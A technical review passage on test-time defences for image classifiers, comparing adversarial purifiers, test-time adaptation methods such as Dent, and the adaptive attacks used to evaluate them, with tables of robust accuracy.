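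DRAM, the purifier from *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder*, works on ImageNet. A masked autoencoder hides random patches of a picture and redraws them from the rest, and DRAM changes the picture until the redrawn patches match. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the gain depends heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Static model | Rotation purifier | DRAM |
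|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 20.38% | 19.94% | 23.21% |
| AutoAttack | 16.08% | 22.69% | 24.84% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 13.90% | 12.35% | 14.05% |

The gains range from 0.15 points under FGSM to 8.76 under AutoAttack. In the first two rows, AutoAttack again does more damage than PGD to the static model but, oddly, less to the purified one. The problem is clearest with the rotation purifier, which slightly lowers accuracy under PGD but apparently adds 6.6 points under AutoAttack. Unaltered images in AutoAttack's output would explain this. The PGD gain of 2.83 points is therefore more believable, although it also comes from a transfer attack. The paper's adaptive attack again uses a joint loss that omits the purification step, and it again became weaker as the weight on the self-supervised loss grew.

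TETRA promises much more. In 2023, Blau, Ganz and colleagues, in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, started from the observation that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look meaningful to people. Following them towards "cat" adds something like whiskers, where an ordinary network's gradients would add noise. TETRA tries to turn the incoming picture $x$ into each class $c$ in turn by solving

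$$\min_{\delta_c}\; L_{\text{cls}}(x + \delta_c,\, c;\, \theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert \delta_c \rVert_2^2$$

and then picks the class whose $\delta_c$ is smallest. The idea is that an attacked horse still looks like a horse, so turning it into a convincing horse should take less change than turning it into a convincing deer. Unlike the other purifiers, TETRA never classifies the altered picture and uses only the size of the alteration.

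The table gives results for a ResNet-50 that had been trained against attacks with an l2 norm of up to 0.5.

| Attack | Static model | TETRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.83% | 87.40% |
| l2, 0.5 | 69.24% | 78.66% |
| l2, 1.0 | 36.21% | 59.82% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 29.04% | 51.66% |
| l-infinity, 16/255 | 0.93% | 14.96% |

TETRA adds about nine percentage points of accuracy against the kind of attack used in training and up to 23 against others. The gains are larger where the static model is weak. At 8/255, for instance, accuracy with purification is 51.66%, still below the 59.4% that the semi-supervised network reaches without a purifier, because that network was trained against that attack.

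The nine-point gain is harder to dismiss, but it was measured with AutoAttack, which seems to have been run on the static classifier. If so, most of the pictures behind the 78.66% were clean, and the rest lay just across a class boundary, where comparing distances works best. An adaptive attacker would include the ten optimisations in the attack and look for a picture that is close to "deer" and far from "horse". To save time, a fast variant of TETRA considers only the classes that the network ranks highest. The attack that Blau and colleagues designed tries to push the true class out of that shortlist, so it doesn't test the distance rule itself.

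A revised version, which uses the name CODIP, appeared at a conference two years later as *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification* (Blau, Ganz and colleagues, 2025). It reports the same maximum gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (23, 20 and 26 points), along with a gain of 22 points on a dataset of flowers.

The entropy add-on of July 2025 by Ma and colleagues is sometimes a large improvement on other purifiers, but they built it for networks without adversarial training. Besides SOAP, they combined it with the contrastive purifier, on an ordinarily trained network:

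| Defence | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.28% | 0.00% |
| Contrastive purifier | 74.94% | 16.01% |
| Contrastive purifier with the add-on | 64.92% | 29.82% |

The add-on raises accuracy by almost 14 points under attack and lowers it by ten on clean images. Mao and colleagues reported 34.4% for their purifier alone on an ordinarily trained network of the same type, about twice what Ma and colleagues found. Even the transfer results therefore vary considerably between laboratories. Ma and colleagues ran the stronger averaged-gradient attack only on the combination with SOAP. None of these results measures a gain over a robust static model.

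Work from 2026 has mostly turned to purifiers built on generative models. Hoang and colleagues removed randomness from theirs, so an attacker who knows the seed can reproduce every step. Under 20 steps of BPDA, their defence kept 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier result they cite. BPDA is an adaptive attack and the figure is high, but BPDA only approximates the gradient here, and the attack that broke SOAP ran for 1,000 iterations. Their classifier was also trained on both original and purified pictures, so the 69.08% does not show a gain over adversarial training.

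*AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 36.87% robust accuracy on ImageNet, the highest among the purifiers it compares, but this comparison also doesn't show what purification adds to a robust network. *TARO* (2026) purifies inputs by optimisation at test time, as SOAP and the contrastive purifier do, but takes its loss from a diffusion model. Its experiments show that attacks which differentiate such a purifier incorrectly can still severely inflate robustness estimates, four years after Croce and colleagues published their advice.

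## Dent and other defences that adjust the model's internal state

Dent, short for defensive entropy minimisation, is a 2021 defence that adjusts a small set of a trained network's parameters for each batch of input images and keeps the rest fixed. It needs no auxiliary task or special training, so a defender can add it to an existing network. Wang and colleagues reported that it raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points.

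### What Dent changes

The adjustable parameters sit in the batch normalisation layers, which keep each channel (the output of one filter) on a standard scale. For a value $z$ in a channel, the layer computes

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ come from training. A static network also takes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from its training data, while Dent recalculates them from the incoming batch. It then changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the entropy of the predictions,

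$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

with $p_k$ for the probability of class $k$. The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. For each batch of 128 pictures, Dent does the following:

1. Start from the trained values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
2. Run the batch through the network, computing $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from it.
3. Take one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the entropy.
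4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to 30 times in the main experiments.
5. Classify the batch, then restore the trained values.

In this basic version, all pictures in a batch share one set of scales and shifts. Dent+ gives each picture its own set and needs only six steps. Its loss is also lower when the batch's predictions are spread evenly over the classes. Apart from a constant, the loss for $b$ pictures is $\sum_i H(p_i) - b\,H(\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average prediction. Each picture's adjustment therefore still depends partly on the other pictures in the batch.

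Dent can also blur the picture, adjusting the blur's strength with the same loss. This step is input purification, and it matters for conventionally trained networks. Against small perturbations of up to 1.5/255, one such network had 8.8% robust accuracy. A fixed blur and ten steps of Dent raised this to 37.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 86.3%. With an adjustable blur, robust accuracy was 45.4% and clean accuracy was 92.5%, because Dent learned to barely blur clean pictures. Wang and colleagues found blurring unnecessary for adversarially trained networks and didn't use it for them.

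### Which way the entropy pushes

Wang and colleagues reason that an attacker pushes a picture across the boundary between two classes, while lowering the entropy of the model's predictions pushes them away from boundaries. That should help if the picture is still on the right side, but if it has already crossed, the same push may take it further into the wrong class.

The gradient of the entropy makes this concrete. If a defender took a step of size $\lambda$ directly on the raw class scores, the score of class $k$ would change by

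$$\Delta s_k = \lambda\, p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

The bracket is never negative for the most probable class, and no other score rises by more. Suppose an attacked picture of a horse gets probabilities of 0.55 for deer, 0.40 for horse and 0.05 for ship. The entropy is 0.845, and with $\lambda = 1$ the score for deer rises by 0.136, while the scores for horse and ship fall by 0.028 and 0.108. The wrong class therefore becomes more probable, as it did with the anti-adversaries purifier.

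Dent can change the predicted label because it adjusts parameters inside the network rather than the scores. Changing $\gamma$ in an early layer alters all the scores at once, and in the batch-wise version it does so for every image in the batch. But the entropy of a single prediction does not indicate which class is correct, so any correction has to come from these indirect effects.

### The reported gains

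The main results come from running AutoAttack on networks adversarially trained by the groups of Carmon, Wong and Ding. The perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy, static | Robust, static | Robust, Dent | Robust, Dent+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.6% | 59.5% | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| Wong | 83.3% | 43.2% | 52.3% | 71.8% |
| Ding | 88.0% | 41.4% | 47.6% | 64.4% |

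Dent+ raised the accuracy of three networks by 13.6 to 18.9 percentage points against attacks with an l2 norm of 0.5. The 82.3% result is remarkable if true, since the best static network on the leaderboard in 2026 still reaches only 73.71%.

Batch-wise Dent's accuracy on the Carmon network kept rising with more steps, from 68.3% after 20 to 74.7% after 30 and 76.1% after 40. Ten steps take 25.9 times as many operations as a plain prediction, and each further step adds roughly 2.5 times the operations of a plain prediction. At that rate, 30 steps would take about 75 times as many operations, and the six steps of Dent+ about 16 times as many.

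Nearly all of the benefit comes from the gradient steps on $\gamma$ and $\beta$. On another adversarially trained network, recalculating $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ alone lowered robust accuracy from 43.8% to 41.8%. Adjusting $\gamma$ and $\beta$ alone raised it to 49.9%, and doing both gave 50.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training already estimates the statistics of attacked images well, and that estimates from a single batch are noisier.

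In one of the ImageNet results, Dent improved accuracy under PGD by more than 14 points and accuracy on clean pictures by more than 20. The gain on clean pictures is puzzling because better resistance to attacks can't explain it, and Wang and colleagues offer no other explanation.

### The last-move advantage

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the defender moving last, which leaves the attacker with an out-of-date gradient. They argue that this differs from obfuscated gradients, partly because the update is deterministic, so the same network and batch always produce the same adapted parameters.

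But a deterministic update is one that an attacker can rehearse. With a private copy of the defence, the attacker can proceed like this:

1. Run Dent on a batch that contains the current version of the attacked picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the classification loss through the adapted network, treating its parameters as fixed.
3. Move the picture along that gradient, within the budget, and run Dent again from the trained values.
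4. Record how badly the newly adapted network does, and keep the best picture found so far.

Although the gradient in step 2 is slightly out of date, the check in step 4 uses exactly the network that will label the picture. The attacker can therefore discard every attempt that Dent would repair and submit one that it would not repair. A hundred attack steps against Dent+ would take somewhat more than 1,600 times the computation of a plain prediction, which is feasible for pictures as small as those in CIFAR-10.

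Dent's parameters depend on all 128 pictures in a batch, and the attacker may not be able to see the 127 that accompany their own. In that case, the attacker has to find a perturbation that works in many possible batches. This makes the attack harder, but the difficulty comes from keeping information secret and would exist whether the attacker or the defender moved last.

### Wang and colleagues' own adaptive attacks

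Wang and colleagues tried two attacks aimed at the adaptation. To deny updates, they attacked the static network and submitted only the finished pictures to Dent, hoping that a strong enough perturbation would spoil the first update. These are their robust accuracies:

| Network | Static model | Attack on static model, tried on Dent | Attack on Dent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventionally trained, 1.5/255 | 11.6% | 82.5% | 21.2% |
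| Adversarially trained, 8/255 | 42.0% | 50.0% | 50.4% |

They concluded that moving last is still an advantage. For the conventionally trained network, though, the table mainly shows that denying updates is a poor attack, since attacking Dent itself does 61 points more damage.

The adversarially trained network appears to gain eight points, but some of that probably comes from a low baseline. The baseline of 42.0% is close to what Wang and colleagues measured when this network used statistics from the test batch, and the network reached 43.8% with its training statistics. The attack is also a transferred AutoAttack, with the same flaw as in the tests of Mao and colleagues' purifier, because at these accuracies more than half of the pictures would have reached Dent unperturbed.

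The other attack mixed attacked and clean pictures in one batch. Clean pictures need no correction, so they might keep the shared parameters close to their trained values. The most extreme batch had one attacked picture and 15 clean ones. At every mixing ratio, Dent exceeded adversarial training's accuracy of 43.8% within ten steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that clean pictures have such low entropy that the attacked one dominates the update.

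That explanation depends on the attacked picture having high entropy, which the attacker controls. When the network is confidently wrong about a picture, the entropy is low and there is almost no update. An attacker can therefore prevent updates more effectively by causing confident errors than by using the denial-of-updates attack.

### Attacking a family of adapted models

Chen and colleagues re-tested Dent+ in their study of transductive defences, which learn from the test inputs, using pictures meant to cause confident mistakes. For each picture, they ran PGD 14 times on the static model. In five runs they pushed the picture towards any wrong class, and in each of the other nine they pushed it towards a particular one. They then kept the result with the highest probability for a wrong class.

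They also built an attack that takes the adaptation into account. The obvious approach is to attack the static model, let the defence adapt to the result, attack the adapted model, and so on. Chen and colleagues call this the fixed point attack. It can go round in circles, because pictures that fool one adapted model may lead the defence to a different model that they don't fool. Their greedy model space attack therefore keeps every model produced so far, $F_0, \dots, F_i$, and looks for pictures that fool them all:

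$$\max_{x'}\; \frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i} L(F_j;\, x', y)$$

Another version maximises the lowest of these losses instead of the average. The idea is that pictures that fool a family of similar models will probably fool the next member too, so the attacker never needs to differentiate through the defence.

The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 random test images, so the static figures differ slightly from those of Wang and colleagues. The last two columns give the lowest accuracy under any of Chen and colleagues' attacks.

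| Network | Static | AutoAttack run on Dent+ | AutoAttack transferred from static | Lowest, usual order | Lowest, sorted batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 57.3% | 80.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| Wong | 42.4% | 69.7% | 48.9% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Ding | 39.7% | 62.8% | 44.8% | 39.1% | 35.0% |

Dent+ appears to improve the Carmon network by 22.8 points under AutoAttack, but by only 1.1 points under the strongest attack. Across the seven networks that Chen and colleagues tested, the gain under the strongest attack ranged from −0.6 to 2.4 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero on 1,000 images.

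Against Dent+, PGD on the static model, keeping the most confident mistakes, did about as much damage as the more elaborate greedy attack. This suggests that Dent+ doesn't move the network very far from its static version, and that AutoAttack overestimated the defence's robustness because it left images too close to the decision boundary.

The last column shows results against an attacker who can also choose the order of the pictures. Chen and colleagues attacked up to 256 pictures, sorted them by true label and sent them on in batches. With ten classes and batches of 128, each batch then contains only about half of the classes. Dent+ rewards an even spread of predictions over all ten, which can push correct predictions into classes missing from the batch. All seven networks scored below their static versions, by 2.5 to 7.7 points. Chen and colleagues give no clean accuracy for sorted batches,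 so part of the loss may come from the sorting alone. If so, Dent+ could also lose accuracy without an attacker, for example when a camera films the same few objects for minutes at a time.

The choice of attack mattered more for other transductive defences. Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) fine-tunes the network on the 1,024 training examples most similar to the incoming picture. With an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, RMC's accuracy was 77.9% under a transferred AutoAttack but 39.6% under the greedy attack, below the static model's 44.3%. Chen and colleagues also trained a new network for every set of attacked pictures, using a standard technique for matching unlabelled test data to labelled training data. This defence's accuracy was 54.0% under the fixed point attack and 5.5% under the greedy one.

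Chen and colleagues did find one defence that held up. When a batch arrives, the defender adversarially trains a new network using random choices that the attacker cannot know. The attacker can train similar networks, so Chen and colleagues attacked ten of them at once. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 54.12%, compared with 45.29% for a single static network, a result they call somewhat surprising.

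The gain is less surprising given the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose network kept about 14 points more accuracy when the attacker ran PGD on an independently trained copy than when the attacker ran it on the network itself. The gain seems to come mostly from hiding the weights rather than from adapting to the test pictures. The defence also needs 110 passes through the training data for every batch. A defender could train a few secret networks in advance with much less computation, but an attacker who can send many queries might gradually learn how they behave.

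### Correcting activations

Two of the defences in the 2022 study by Croce and colleagues change the model's activations, the values passed from layer to layer, but not its weights.

SODEF changes the features $z$ from a trained network according to a differential equation, $dz/dt = h(z)$. A numerical solver runs the equation from time 0 to time 5 and passes the result to the final layers. The equation is meant to bring the features to stable resting points, so that small disturbances die out. In the simplest case, $dz/dt = -(z - z^*)$, the distance to the resting point $z^*$ shrinks by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, so an attacker's shift of 1 would shrink to about 0.007. But if the attack has already moved the features of a horse into the region where the equation leads to the resting point for deer, the solver will move them closer to that point.

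On a network trained with the TRADES variant of adversarial training, SODEF's robust accuracy fell from the reported 57.76% to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred APGD perturbations from the static network. The static network scored 53.9% under AutoAttack. SODEF had scored 60.9% on the same 1,000 pictures under a transferred AutoAttack, whose output included unaltered pictures that raised the measured accuracy by almost nine points. For l2 attacks, SODEF scored 58.2% and the static network 59.1%.

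Closed-loop control adds a correction $u_i$ to the activations of each layer $i$. It assumes that the activations of clean pictures lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. The defence finds this surface with principal component analysis or a small autoencoder, then uses gradient descent to choose corrections that bring the activations closer to it.

With two activations, the surface might be the line where they are equal. A clean picture sits at (2, 2), and an attack moves it to (3, 1). The nearest point on the line is (2, 2), so the correction undoes the attack. An attack that moves the picture to (3, 3) keeps it on the line, so the defence does not correct it.

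The original paper reported 50% robust accuracy at the small budget of 2/255 and 11% at 8/255. It argued that adaptive attacks were infeasible because they would require driving the corrections to zero and differentiating through the optimisation. Croce and colleagues reject both arguments because the defence can fail with nonzero corrections and an attacker can approximate the gradient. In another use of BPDA, they treated the corrections as constants added in the last forward pass.

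No trained network was available, so they trained their own and searched for settings that the inventors had not documented. At 2/255, their version went through the following attacks:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD on the static model, transferred | 34.5% |
| PGD with BPDA on the defence | 9.5% |
| APGD with BPDA on the defence | 5.6% |

The static model scored 0.0%, so the defence gains 5.6 points but makes predictions take 59 times as long. The 34.5% is well below the published 50%, so the original's accuracy might not have fallen quite as far. It is unlikely to have stayed much higher, though, because the weakness is in the method rather than the settings.

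### One picture that changes the label of another

When a defence adapts the model to a whole batch, one user's pictures can change how the network labels other users' pictures in that batch. A static model doesn't have this risk. Robust accuracy doesn't measure it, because that metric counts only mistakes on the pictures the attacker alters.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, described an attack on models that adapt to their test inputs. The attacker knows the network, can read the other pictures in the batch and inserts some of their own. The attacker then uses PGD to adjust the inserted pictures until the network gives a chosen wrong label to a chosen picture elsewhere in the batch.

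The simplest route is through $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. Suppose one activation takes the values 1, 2, 2 and 3 on four honest pictures, and the attacker controls a fifth. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the picture with the value 3 comes out of the normalisation layer as follows:

| Centre of the batch | Fifth value is 2 | Fifth value is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.58 | −0.25 |
| Median | 1.58 | 0.22 |

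The attacker's 12 raises the mean from 2 to 4, so a value that had been above average is now below it, and subtracting the mean makes it negative. Most networks then set negative values to zero, so the feature disappears from the clean image.

In the experiments, the batches held 200 pictures with simulated corruptions such as noise or fog, and the inserted pictures could have any valid pixel values. On CIFAR-10, 10 inserted pictures gave the victim the chosen label in 25.87% of trials, 20 in 55.47% and 40 in 92.80%. On ImageNet, five inserted pictures did so in 80.80% of trials. These networks only recalculated $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. Tent, the earlier method from which Dent takes its loss, also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and the attack with 40 pictures still worked against Tent in 83.87% of trials.

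Wu and colleagues did not test Dent, but its batch-wise version uses the same parameters for every picture in a batch, so it should have the same weakness. Its reset confines the damage to one batch. An adversarially trained network also helps, but an attack with 32 inserted pictures still succeeded more than 70% of the time on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues note that methods that adapt to one picture at a time, such as test-time training with reset, avoid the risk.

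Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, repair the normalisation by replacing the mean with the median. They prove that a single malicious value can move a mean arbitrarily far. The median stays within the range of the benign values as long as more than half are benign. The change needs no training and fits into existing adaptation methods.

The results below are for networks that only recalculate their statistics. A fifth of each batch is malicious, or a tenth for ImageNet.

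| Dataset, with corruptions | Attack success, mean | Attack success, median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.91% | 19.16% | 14.92% | 15.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.78% | 2.80% | 40.08% | 40.77% |
| ImageNet | 97.78% | 0.36% | 66.62% | 69.55% |

Another test used batches of only three pictures, one of them malicious, and a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The malicious picture changed the network's label for a chosen pixel in another picture in 69.17% of trials with the mean and in none with the median.

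The near-zero figures should be read with caution. The theorem covers the centre of the batch but not its spread, which MedBN still computes as an average of squared distances. In the small example, the median keeps the honest value positive, but the inflated spread shrinks it from 1.58 to 0.22. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread, which defended strongly but reduced accuracy too much. A median also depends on only one value at a time, so it gives gradient attacks such as PGD little guidance. Part of the measured resistance may therefore be due to a weakness of PGD.

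Park and colleagues' finding that malicious pictures clustered at low entropy also counts against the entropy argument for Dent. Several adaptation methods filter out high-entropy pictures on the assumption that those are the harmful ones. When malicious pictures made up 20% of a batch, at least 15% of what passed the filter was still malicious.

### Robust adaptation in 2026

Recent work focuses more on defending adaptation methods than on using them as defences. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) proposes SAFER, a wrapper around existing adaptation methods. It replaces the prediction for each picture with a weighted average of the predictions for the picture and several randomly altered copies. A blur or another filter removes fine detail from every copy, along with much of the perturbation.

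SAFER measures how strongly each version's features correlate with those of the others, drops the version with the lowest correlation, and weights the rest by their scores. If the original picture scores 0.2 and three copies score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, SAFER drops the original and gives the copies weights of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. The adaptation method then lowers its loss, such as entropy, on this weighted average. An attacked picture therefore has less influence on its own label and on later updates.

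In Koziak and Guo's formula, the correlation is averaged over the batch, so all pictures in the batch share the same weights. In a heavily attacked batch, SAFER would therefore discard the originals of clean pictures along with those of attacked ones. To preserve accuracy on clean pictures, Koziak and Guo also offer a variant that gives an original more weight when its features agree with those of its copies.

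They report better resistance to PGD with several adaptation methods, at competitive clean accuracy, on three datasets. Each dataset tests a classifier on kinds of picture it was not trained on. Their comparisons include TeSLA, a teacher-student method in which one version of the network supplies the training targets for another. Weighting by agreement also beat a plain average over the same copies.

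These tests use transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the images in advance on a substitute network and knows neither the adapted model nor SAFER. SAFER relies on blurring to remove most of the perturbation. An attacker who knows about the filters could average gradients over many random copies, as EoT does, to look for a perturbation that survives the filtering. The model would then assign the blurred copies the same wrong class, and SAFER would give those copies the highest weights.

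### Purifying the input and adapting the model together

A defender can change both the input and the model. *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* does this for objects, such as chairs and desks, represented as 1,024 points in space. A purifier called PointDP first rebuilds the object with a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noise into realistic data in small steps. The classifier then learns from its own predictions on the purified objects, which is called self-training.

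Self-training, like entropy minimisation, can easily reinforce mistakes, so the method has two safeguards. It learns only from predictions whose confidence exceeds the recent average, after correcting for classes that the network predicts too often. It also keeps the mean and covariance of the features close to those of the clean training data, which is the alignment in the table below.

The experiment removed parts of the method in turn. These are results for a classifier called PCT on a stream that mixes clean objects with four kinds of attack:

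| Parts in use | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, attacks on the classifier | Accuracy, attacks on purifier and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 30.6% | 53.3% |
| Self-training, fixed threshold | 88.9% | 30.7% | 56.1% |
| Self-training, adaptive threshold | 87.9% | 33.8% | 59.8% |
| Self-training and alignment | 86.6% | 47.6% | 68.5% |
| Purification | 73.9% | 74.7% | 66.2% |
| All parts | 77.6% | 80.1% | 76.9% |

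Against attacks on the classifier alone, most of the gain comes from purification, which raises accuracy by 44.1 points. Adapting the model through self-training and alignment adds 17.0 points without purification and only 5.4 on top of it. When the attacks also account for the purifier, purification adds 12.9 points, while adaptation adds 15.2 by itself and 10.7 on top of purification. With PointNet++, another classifier, adaptation added 25.1 points on top of purification under these attacks. Purification also lowers clean accuracy by more than 15 points, and adaptation recovers fewer than four of them.

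The two parts are not tested equally, however. In the last column the attacker knows the purifier, but in every test against white-box attacks the attacker sees only the classifier's original weights, not the updated ones. The attacks are therefore adaptive against purification but only transfer attacks against self-training, which may explain some of adaptation's apparent advantage.

The paper argues that hidden weights do not explain the improvement, because it also appears under two black-box attacks, which use a model's outputs but not its gradients. But those attacks need to query a model many times. If they queried the original classifier, they were also transfer attacks. If they queried a model that was learning between queries, its changing outputs alone would weaken the attack. A fairer test would let the attacker simulate the self-training on the whole stream, as Chen and colleagues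 did with Dent's updates.

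## Purification with diffusion models

SOAP takes its loss from a task that shares an encoder with the classifier, so the defender has to train the classifier specifically for SOAP. A generative purifier is a separate network, trained on clean photographs to model what they look like, and the defender can put it in front of any existing classifier. Its training uses no labels or attacks, so it isn't tied to one kind of attack. Two such purifiers, from 2021 and 2022, appeared to beat adversarial training.

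### Following a score network

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, trained a network to remove random noise. For a clean picture $x$ and a noisy copy $\tilde{x}$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the score network $s$ learns to minimise

$$\lVert \tilde{x} + \sigma^2 s(\tilde{x}) - x \rVert_2^2$$

If noise has raised a red value from 120 to 150, a perfect score network would supply a correction of −30. Yoon and colleagues treat an attack as one more kind of noise, and purify a picture by taking small steps in the direction of the score:

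$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s(x_{t-1})$$

Earlier purifiers of this family typically needed more than 1,000 steps, while this one needs about ten.

The first version started purification directly from the incoming picture. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.87% under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the output scores for random nearby pictures. When an attack without gradient access beats one that uses gradients, that is one of the warning signs from 2018. Yoon and colleagues responded by adding noise before purification to drown out the perturbation, with a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 on the scale from 0 to 255. The noise makes the answer random, so the defence averages the class probabilities over ten runs. Robust accuracy was then 80.80% under SPSA and 69.71% under the strongest attack tried, BPDA with averaging over random draws.

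Croce and colleagues noticed that BPDA was unnecessary. The purifier consists only of forward passes through a network, so an attacker can compute its gradient directly. Ten steps of APGD, each averaged over 200 random runs, lowered robust accuracy to 33.7%. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, later measured 33.48% with their own attack, so the figure seems reliable. This is still a large gain over the static model, a conventionally trained network with 0.0% robust accuracy. However, purification lowers clean accuracy from 95.80% to 86.14% and makes prediction take 176 times as long.

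### How DiffPure works

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a year later, uses a full diffusion model. Such a model has a forward process that gradually turns a picture into noise and a learned reverse process that turns noise into a picture. DiffPure runs the forward process only part of the way, to a time $t^*$ between 0 and 1. For an attacked picture $x_a$ this takes a single calculation:

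$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows. The reverse process then goes back to time 0 in steps of length $h = 0.001$. With $\beta(t)$ for the rate at which the forward process adds noise, each step is

$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{\beta(t)\,h}{2}\big[x + 2\,s(x,t)\big] + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\;\varepsilon'$$

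The score network $s$ now also receives the time $t$, which indicates how much noise to expect, and each step adds a little fresh noise $\varepsilon'$. On CIFAR-10, $t^*$ is 0.1, so purification takes 100 steps. The classifier then labels the purified image.

Diffusion models normally put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The table uses the 1,000-step noise schedule that Lee and Kim give. The last two columns convert the noise back to the scale from 0 to 255 and compare it with a perturbation of 8.

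| Forward steps | Factor on the picture | Noise, scale −1 to 1 | Noise, scale 0 to 255 | Noise relative to perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.994 | 0.108 | 14 | 1.7× |
| 100 | 0.947 | 0.321 | 43 | 5.4× |
| 200 | 0.812 | 0.584 | 92 | 11.5× |
| 300 | 0.630 | 0.777 | 157 | 19.7× |

If an attack raises a pixel's red value from 120 to 128, 100 diffusion steps add noise more than five times as large as that change. Someone who saw only the noisy value and had to guess whether it started at 120 or 128 would be right about 54% of the time.

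The noise hides the whole perturbation much less well, because an attack shifts thousands of values in a coordinated pattern and random noise averages out over that pattern. If the attack changes all 3,072 values by its full budget, someone who had both candidate pictures could tell which one was under the noise almost every time at 100 steps and about 92% of the time at 300. Information about the attack therefore survives, and robustness depends on whether the denoising network and the classifier respond to it.

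### Removing the attack without removing the horse

Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures move closer together as the noise grows. The theorem holds for any diffusion time, but it doesn't establish how close the two are at the time DiffPure uses. More noise also removes more of the picture, and the reverse process has to fill in what is missing. If the noise hides a horse's head, the network may well generate a deer's head instead.

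A second theorem limits the distance between the purified picture $\hat{x}$ and the clean one. With high probability,

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \delta \rVert + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_1 + \gamma\, C_2$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's perturbation, $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $t^*$. Nie and colleagues use it to argue that $t^*$ should not be too large, which is fair. But the bound is smallest when $t^*$ is zero and no purification takes place. At 100 steps the perturbation contributes at most 3.5 and the middle term more than 26, so the theorem cannot explain why purification helps.

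The experiments show both sides of the trade-off. As $t^*$ increased, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell, peaking between 0.075 and 0.15 depending on the attack. Lee and Kim found the same pattern with their stronger attack, where robust accuracy peaked at 200 steps.

GDMP, a related purifier, guides denoising so that the result stays similar to the input. If the input has been attacked, this guidance preserves the attack as well as the image content. In Lee and Kim's tests, one kind of guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75% but lowered robust accuracy from 38.44% to 6.88%.

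Purification doesn't usually restore the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small local changes and finds few regions where the perturbation disappears. More often, the purifier weakens it or turns it in a consistent direction.

### The original results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with a conventionally trained Wide-ResNet-28 on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures. DiffPure had 89.02% accuracy on clean pictures and 70.64% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, which used gradients through the whole defence and averaged over 20 random runs. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture, without extra training data, had 65.24% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 had 40.93% robust accuracy, compared with 37.89% for adversarial training.

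The advantage looked greatest against attacks that adversarial training had not covered. This comparison uses a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. StAdv, in the last row, moves parts of the picture slightly instead of changing their colour.

| Attack | Adversarial training against l-infinity attacks | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 49.0% | 70.0% |
| l2, 1.0 | 19.2% | 70.9% |
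| StAdv | 4.8% | 55.0% |

DiffPure is slow, though. At $t^* = 0.1$, labelling one CIFAR-10 picture takes 10.56 seconds, about 190 times the 0.055 seconds needed for a plain prediction. At the ImageNet setting, it takes 17.14 seconds, 276 times as long as a plain prediction. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out real-time use.

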